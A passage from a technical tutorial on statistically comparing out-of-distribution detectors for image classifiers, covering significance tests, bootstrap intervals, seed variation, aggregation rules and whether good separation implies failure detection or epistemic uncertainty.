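a 2025 study of skin-cancer classifiers — uses the correlated version of the test when both curves come from the same data and the uncorrelated version when they come from different data. In the correlated version, the tester takes each outlier, finds the share of ID inputs that score below it under each detector, and subtracts one share from the other. The tester then does the same for each ID input, using the share of outliers that score above it. If these differences have variances $v_{\text{out}}$ and $v_{\text{ID}}$, the standard error of the AUROC difference is

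$$\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{out}}} + \frac{v_{\text{ID}}}{n_{\text{ID}}}}$$

An AUROC difference more than 1.96 times this size is significant at the 5% level.

DeLong's test works only for AUROC, while a paired bootstrap works for any measure. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses DeLong's test for AUROC and a bootstrap for the area under the precision-recall curve.

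1. Draw as many ID inputs as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same with the outliers.
2. Look up both detectors' scores for the drawn inputs.
3. Compute the measure for each detector. For FPR@95, set each threshold again from the drawn ID scores.
4. Record the difference between the two detectors.
5. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences are the ends of a 95% interval.

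Drawing the two groups separately keeps their sizes fixed. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) does this with 2,000 draws, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on outlier detection, with 10,000. Both use the draws to calculate an interval for each AUROC. More draws make the ends of the interval more precise, but they can't make up for a small test set.

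### Images from the same class

The calculations so far treat every image as independent evidence. But a detector that accepts one Galápagos fur seal will probably accept the next, so we learn much less about how it handles new kinds of outlier from 100 photographs of fur seals than from 100 photographs of different species.

For NINCO, at an FPR@95 of 16.9%, the formula for independent images gives a standard error of 0.5 points. If the share of images that a detector accepts varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over NINCO's 64 classes has a standard error of about 20/√64, or 2.5 points, which is five times as large. The same concern applies to SSB-hard, because Zhang and colleagues report that its 49,000 images come from only 980 classes. It matters much less for Fi-ImageNet-1k, where most kinds of thing appear only once.

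To allow for this, the tester can change the first step of the bootstrap. For NINCO, they would draw 64 class names with replacement and include all of a class's images each time its name is drawn. Both detectors must get the same classes. The tester can still draw ID images one at a time, because the task fixes the ID classes.

Resampling individual images is correct if the system will encounter only the outlier classes in the test. Usually, though, the test classes are meant to represent others like them, and then resampling whole classes is better. The confidence interval will be unreliable with only a handful of classes, and a set with one class can't show how results vary between classes.

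### Variation between training runs

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training data, and therefore its scores. Neither DeLong's test nor a bootstrap over images accounts for this variation. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) trained its medical image classifiers six times. For one pair of methods, DeLong's test combined over the six runs gave a z-value of −8.2, which is overwhelming evidence that those particular networks differ. But the 95% interval for the mean difference across runs was −0.005 to +0.032, so another set of runs might favor the other method.

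The amount of variation depends heavily on the data. *DUO* (2026) reports a detector's AUROC, averaged over three outlier sets, for five runs that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points with CelebA (photographs of faces) as the ID data, 0.44 with CIFAR-10 and 1.72 with CIFAR-100. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) measures two sources of random variation separately on CIFAR-10. The AUROC varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points between three trained classifiers, but only about a tenth as much when the detector's random starting weights changed. Rerunning the detector on a single classifier would therefore miss most of the variation.

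Three runs give a poor estimate of a detector's mean score. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.2 points either way. Some detectors need even more runs. In *CatchBench* (2026), which tests anomaly detectors on records of AI agents' work, quadrupling the number of runs changed one detector's mean score by more than 0.10.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how often chance determines which method scores best. They split a dataset's classes at random into ID classes and outliers, trained a network on the ID classes, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of five methods. They then simulated a typical published comparison 10,000 times by drawing five results per method and comparing the averages. ODIN, OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to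 the classifier) and temperature scaling (which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax) each had a substantial chance of coming first on every dataset. Only six pairings showed a significant difference with five or fewer runs, and some showed none even with 1,000.

Those results depend on luck in both the training run and the class split. When Kirchheim and colleagues kept the split fixed on handwritten digits, the softmax score's AUROC still varied considerably over 100 seeds. But they seem to have drawn each method's five results separately, so one method could get easier splits than another. Testing every detector on the same splits and networks would remove some of this variation. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) supports this kind of pairing. It measures how much detectors' decisions change when the fit set changes. Overall instability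 varied by a few percent between seeds, but it rose and fell almost together for all the scores, so the differences between them varied much less.

The practical method is to compute the difference in performance between two detectors on each trained network and put an interval around the mean of those differences. Repeated train-test splits of one dataset are not independent, because they reuse the same images. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) compares detectors over 100 such splits, and a test that treats them as 100 independent experiments will understate the uncertainty.

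A different training recipe can also change how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The combination of detector and network explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than the choice of detector alone. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal features, had the best mean rank (5.15), but it was also among the best or nearly best detectors on the network with the original training recipe, so a comparison on that network alone would favor it.

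### Combining results from several outlier sets

The choice of outlier sets usually affects the results more than the choice of images within a set. For the 14 larger sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues examined, FPR@95 had a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points between sets, depending on the classifier, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 points between random subsets of one set. A standard error can't account for the choice of sets, because they aren't a random sample of all possible sets. Testers can only report the result for each set separately and say how they combined the results.

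The rule for combining them can decide the winner. Here are invented values of FPR@95 for two detectors on three sets:

| Outlier set or rule | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (8,000 images) | 10% | 14% | A |
| Set 2 (1,000 images) | 20% | 24% | A |
| Set 3 (1,000 images) | 60% | 40% | B |
| All outliers pooled | 16.0% | 17.6% | A |
| Mean over the sets | 30% | 26% | B |
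| Mean rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Worst set | 60% | 40% | B |

Pooling the outlier sets weights each one by its size, which is rarely related to how often such outliers occur in use. If someone pooled SSB-hard, NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, SSB-hard would supply 88% of the images. A plain mean of the per-set results weights the sets equally, which is also arbitrary but easy to see.

The mean rank ignores the size of each difference, so A's 4-point lead on set 1 counts as much as B's 20-point lead on set 3. It also depends on which other detectors are in the table. Suppose we add two detectors that both do worse than A and B on the first two sets but fall between them on set 3. A then ranks first, first and fourth, for a mean of 2.00, while B ranks second, second and first, for a mean of 1.67. B now has the better mean rank, although neither detector's results have changed.

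Ranks are more useful when the measures have very different scales across datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use them for this reason in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They apply a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, then compare the detectors in pairs and report the groups that they can't distinguish from the winner. Reporting a group is more honest than naming a single winner. However, they count results on the same data under two related measures as separate evidence, which probably makes the groups too small.

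Judging detectors by the outlier set where they do worst is right when no kind of outlier may get through too often, but this rule is the most easily distorted by a single contaminated or very small set.

If the weights match the mix of outliers expected in use, A is better in the example when fewer than one in six outliers resemble set 3. Testers should choose whichever rule they use before seeing the results.

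### Picking the best of many detectors

A tester who tries many detectors and reports the best result will usually overstate that detector's performance. Suppose 21 detectors all have a true FPR@95 of 65%, and each is tested on 655 outliers. If their errors were independent, the lowest of the 21 results would be about 61.5% on average, an apparent gain of 3.5 points from luck alone. Detectors scored on the same images make similar errors, which reduces this gain. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be about 1.6 points.

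The subsets that Rozumnyi and colleagues drew don't test for this, because each came from the same full set used to pick the best detector. The average over the subsets was therefore bound to agree with the full result, including any part of it that was due to chance.

As with thresholds and other settings, the remedy is to choose the detector on one collection of outliers and report its result on another with different classes. A detector that did well on the first collection by luck then has no advantage on the second. If there are too few outliers to set some aside permanently, the tester can pick a detector on one half and test it on the other, swap the halves, and average the two results. This average estimates how well the selection procedure works, since the tester may pick a different detector on each half.

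The same rule applies to choosing when to stop training. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined 12 detectors of unusual graphs (networks of linked items). Using the test labels to choose the stopping point raised every detector's result by at least 2 points over both other ways of choosing it, in each of three training runs.

Testing many pairs of detectors for significance causes a similar problem. Twenty-one detectors form 210 pairs, so if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about ten "significant" differences on average. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With three comparisons, as in the mammography study, the smallest must be below 0.0167, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A tester who names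 one comparison in advance doesn't need the correction.

### What a comparison table should contain

A useful table has a row for each outlier set, listing its number of images and classes and every detector's AUROC and FPR@95. The caption should give the number of ID images. For the most important comparison, the table should also give the difference between the two detectors with a paired 95% interval, and specify whether the interval accounts for variation from new images, new classes or new training runs.

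For results from several training runs, the table should give the number of runs, the mean and the standard deviation, and every detector should be tested on the same networks. Any overall row should come with the rule and weights used to compute it. The caption should also state how many detectors and settings the testers tried, including those they left out, and which outliers they used to choose among them. If space is limited, the interval for the difference between detectors is more useful than separate error bars for each one, because readers can't work out a paired interval from separate error bars.

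## What good separation does not show

A careful comparison can show that one detector separates a clean set of outliers from the ID data better than another. The two lists of scores are not enough to show that the detector recognises unfamiliar data in general, that its score measures what the model does not know, or that the system will make fewer mistakes with the detector in place. People often use such a result to support these broader claims.

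### Recognising unfamiliar data in general

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the training features, and the softmax score measures the classifier's uncertainty among its own labels. A classifier need not learn features that its task doesn't require, so a new object can get the same features, and the same confident label, as a familiar one.

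The simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it labelled with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks probably also distinguish dogs from them, and a plot of the features showed the dogs almost entirely overlapping the cats. The softmax score can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

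Distinguishing three classes requires very few features, so this is an extreme case. To see whether the problem persists with 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues built an oracle for each of four networks trained on ImageNet. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on labelled feature vectors from ImageNet and the outlier set, then tested on new examples of each. They treat its AUROC as the best any detector could achieve with those features and attribute the remaining error to "indistinguishable" features.

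They then measured how much of the Mahalanobis score's error comes from "irrelevant" features, which vary among the inputs but don't help to separate the outliers. For this they pooled the features of the ID images and outliers, found the directions in which the pool varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If $A_{\text{all}}$ is the AUROC with all features, $A_{\text{sel}}$ the AUROC with the selected ones and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ that of the oracle, the error splits into three parts:

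$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the AUROC is 75% with all features, 87% with the selected features and 90% for the oracle. Of the 25 points of error, 10 come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant ones and 3 from other causes.

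In the experiment, selecting features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With the two vision transformers, it made the Mahalanobis score perform almost as well as the oracle. The networks had therefore learned most of the useful distinctions, but the score gave them too little weight.

A developer can't select the best features in advance because they depend on the outliers. With one vision transformer, the 32 feature directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on textures and iNaturalist plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using in-distribution data alone. On ImageNet-OOD with vision transformers, they were little better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

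Larger networks reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. The largest one tested, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5 points of error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the features of the last layer before the logits. A detector that uses curved boundaries or earlier layers might do better.

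A second oracle experiment, by Paplhám and colleagues, supports the point that detectors leave useful information in the features unused. They trained age predictors on APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs with several people's guesses of each subject's age. The near outliers were drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had mistaken for human faces. Fourteen uncertainty methods had AUROCs between 48.0% and 67.5% on these outliers, but a linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples reached 98.3%.

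Some of that 98.3% comes from the source of the pictures, because the linear classifier also separated APPA-REAL from real faces in the outliers' source collection, with an AUROC of 93.6%. But within that collection, it separated real faces from the drawings, dolls and animals with an AUROC of 95.6%. So the features contain information about whether a picture shows a human face, and the uncertainty methods make little use of it.

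The detectors can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, and some results are much better, such as ViM's on iNaturalist plants. A score that measures distance or uncertainty can identify new objects well when they usually produce unusual features or uncertain predictions. The dog example proves that such a score can fail, and the ImageNet experiments show that it often fails in part. How often it fails on the outliers a system will receive is an empirical question.

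The methods also need no outlier data, which is a large practical advantage. The obvious alternative, training the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", can miss outliers that don't resemble the examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The classifier that Shafaei and colleagues trained on validation outliers had the same weakness.

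Li and colleagues make a strong case against treating any of these scores as a general test of unfamiliarity, but a weaker case against using them. High AUROCs on several varied outlier sets still count in a detector's favor. But the best possible score depends on the outliers, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detector would separate outliers that differ from the training data in ways none of those sets covered.

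### Measuring what the model does not know

Papers on uncertainty often use OOD detection to test whether a score measures "epistemic" uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. The other part, "aleatoric" uncertainty, comes from the inputs themselves. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that even an expert can't tell whether it shows a cat or a dog.

Researchers can measure a model's ignorance about an input by its regret, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images, two classes and the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label.

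| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the label is "cat" | 50% | 100% |
| Model's probability for "cat" | 50% | 55% |
| Expected loss of the model | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Expected loss of the best prediction | 0.69 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.60 |

No prediction for image 1 could be better than the model's, so the regret is zero even though the model is completely undecided. For image 2, a better model would have been certain, so all the loss is avoidable. Image 1 nevertheless gets a slightly more outlying softmax score, −0.50 against −0.55 for image 2.

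Real images cause the same confusion. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so several labels are correct and the classifier is justifiably uncertain. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, logit-based scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6.

Regret is hard to measure because most datasets give each image a single label, not the true probability of each label. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They tested 14 uncertainty methods by rejecting the images with the highest scores first and calculating the average regret of the rest. They averaged this over every possible share of accepted images and adjusted for some methods also making better predictions.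 They then ranked the methods by the result and compared that ranking with the rankings by AUROC on near outliers (CIFAR-100) and far outliers (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes).

These are the ranks of five of the 14 methods, with 1 the best:

| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers | Finding regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (several separately trained networks) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
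| DDU (density of the features) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidential network (outputs a distribution over class probabilities) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| SWAG (samples networks from late in training) | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 3 |

SWAG and SNGP rank near the bottom by AUROC but are among the three best methods at finding avoidable error. Across all 14 methods, the regret ranking has a rank correlation of 0.18 with the AUROC ranking on near outliers and 0.04 with the one on far outliers, while the correlation between the near and far rankings is 0.92. NatPN comes last in all three rankings. Without it, the correlations with regret fall to about −0.03 and −0.20, and the correlation between the near and far rankings is still 0.90.

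The correlation of 0.18 is based on only fourteen methods. If we treat them as a random sample, its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.65. The agreement also varies between datasets. On APPA-REAL the correlations were higher, at 0.64 for near outliers and 0.47 for far ones. Paplhám and colleagues also tested eight smaller image collections, including ones of plankton and tree species. For the five on which the regret ranking was stable between training runs, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.52, with a median of 0.21.

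Regret also depends on the choice of loss. If the loss only counts whether the predicted class is right, the model's prediction for image 2 has no regret, because "cat" is correct. With this loss, the CIFAR-10H correlations rise to 0.53 for near outliers and 0.34 for far ones. Regret rankings under different losses correlate with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44, so there is no single correct regret ranking for judging the AUROC.

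The regret test uses only ID images, since a picture of an airplane has no correct label for a classifier of cats and dogs. One could reasonably object that having no class for airplanes is also a kind of ignorance, and that OOD detection tests for exactly this. In that case, "what the model does not know" covers at least two different things, and a method can detect one well and the other badly. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the decision a score is meant to support, which avoids the argument over what counts as ignorance.

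Detecting outliers and detecting the model's errors would conflict even if every score were perfect. Paplhám and colleagues built a problem with one input variable, for which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. In one region the function changes rapidly and the model fits it badly, another region has few training examples, and a third has a lot of noise. They calculated the ideal score for each task and used it to reject 20% of the inputs. The ideal regret score rejected inputs where the model was wrong, and the ideal OOD score rejected those where training data were sparse. Of the inputs rejected by at least one score, at most 35% were rejected by both.

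As ID training data grows, a model's epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero, but airplanes remain outliers for a classifier of cats and dogs. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer represented uncertainty about its weights. As they added training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier. Judging the classifier's uncertainty estimates by how well they detect outliers would therefore suggest that more training data made them worse.

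### Reducing the system's mistakes

Many papers on OOD detection say its purpose is to prevent a classifier from making mistakes without warning. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the standard test instead checks whether a detector can tell outliers from ID inputs. The stated purpose requires telling wrong predictions from right ones, which they call failure detection.

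An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A classifier receives 1,000 images, of which 40 show objects from new classes. It mislabels 96 of the other 960. The system can send 100 images to a person, so each detector rejects the 100 it rates most outlying.

| | Images | Detector A rejects | Detector B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| ID images with a wrong prediction | 96 | 6 | 60 |
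| ID images with a correct prediction | 864 | 54 | 10 |
| Mistakes remaining | 136 without a detector | 90 | 46 |

Detector A scores every outlier above every ID image, so its AUROC is 100%. Its scores are unrelated to whether the classifier is right about an ID image, so the 60 ID images it rejects are a random sample, and the classifier is wrong about only six of them. If detector B gives one score to everything it rejects and a lower one to everything else, its AUROC is 84%. Yet the system makes about half as many mistakes with B as with A.

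Detector A is still the better choice if accepting an outlier does more than 5.4 times as much harm as mislabelling a familiar object. B leaves 10 accepted outliers and 36 mislabelled familiar objects, while A leaves 90 mislabelled familiar objects but no accepted outliers.

Real results show the same pattern, but less strongly. Paplhám and colleagues tested methods on CIFAR-10H. The methods' ranking by how well their scores picked out likely mistakes on ID images had a correlation of 0.40 with their ranking on near outliers and 0.16 with their ranking on far ones.

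Jaeger and colleagues recommend a measure called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The tester accepts inputs one at a time, starting with the most familiar, and records the share of mistakes among those accepted so far. The AURC is the average of these shares, so lower is better. Suppose the predictions for five inputs, from most to least familiar, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The shares are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.20. Swapping the third and fourth inputs would lower the AURC to 0.13.

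The AURC counts the classifier's mistakes directly, so it also reflects any change a detector makes to the classifier. ConfidNet, which adds a small network to estimate the probability that a prediction is right, separates right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100 better than a method that averages 50 softmax outputs with random parts of the network switched off. But training with random parts switched off also made the classifier more accurate. The averaging method had an AURC of 6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet, so it leaves fewer mistakes overall. If the tester measured only the separation of right from wrong predictions, a detector could score better by making the classifier worse, as long as the extra mistakes were easy to spot.

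Like the AUROC, the AURC averages over thresholds that no user would choose. It also depends on how many outliers the test contains, as precision does. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a measure taken at one particular share of accepted inputs may suit some applications better.

They used the AURC to compare methods from several fields on ordinary test images, altered images and new classes. The table gives their results for two scores on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. "Unseen varieties" are types missing from the training data, such as a new kind of flower, that belong to a broad category the classifier was trained on.

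| Test images | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The figures for new classes are higher mainly because these tests add thousands of outliers, and accepting any of them counts as a mistake. These tests also leave out the in-distribution images that the classifier mislabels, which makes them close to the standard test for outliers. Mahalanobis has the lower AURC on two of the three sets of new classes. But softmax has the lower AURC on all the other images, and on unseen varieties its AURC is less than half that of Mahalanobis.

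Jaeger and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, the softmax score, alone or averaged, was the best or close to the best on ordinary test images and on every kind of shift except new classes. They also found that rounding can make this score look much worse than it is. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones fell from 94.9% to 85.9% when they computed the softmax with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers. A new detector could appear to beat softmax only because of rounding.

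Training that improves separation can make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers, on CIFAR-10. It improved OOD detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. A team that looked only at AUROC would count the change as an improvement, even if most of the unusual inputs in use were known objects under poor conditions.

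### Defining outliers by what the model gets wrong

The disagreement is greatest for covariate shift. Suppose the 40 outliers in the invented example were foggy photographs of known objects, and the classifier labelled 30 of them correctly. Detector A would reject all 40, preventing 10 mistakes but discarding 30 correct answers, and its AUROC would still be 100%.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define what a detector should reject in terms of the deployed model. The detector should reject any input the model can't classify correctly, whatever the reason, and accept shifted inputs that the model classifies correctly. The detector should always reject objects from new classes, since no available label is right for them, but it may need to reject a foggy photograph for a weak network and accept the same photograph for a strong one.

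A model-specific definition changes how we should read some published failures. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples, four scores based on its logits also accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions. The scores completely failed to separate the two datasets. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have labelled many of its examples correctly, and under a model-specific definition those examples should be accepted. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many of the accepted examples the model mislabelled.

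A model-specific test has drawbacks too. It requires correct labels for the shifted inputs, and the set of inputs to reject changes with every classifier, which makes results from different papers harder to compare. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. A classifier that is right about half of its foggy photographs may be unreliable on all of them, and a cautious user might prefer to reject the whole group.

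### When separating outliers is the goal

When the user wants to find the outliers themselves and there is no classifier whose mistakes matter, the AUROC or the FPR@95 on outliers of the relevant kind measures success directly. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of anomaly detection on unlabelled data with no underlying task. Other examples are a machine that removes glass and stones from wheat but doesn't have to name the variety, a search through wildlife photographs for species that aren't yet in the catalogue, and a check for stray images in a training set.

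Detecting a shift can also be useful while the classifier is still right. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the staff don't know how accurate the classifier is on the new scans until someone labels a sample of them. A detector that separates the new scans from the old ones can show them that they need those labels. For this purpose, flagging a scan that the classifier labels correctly isn't a false alarm.
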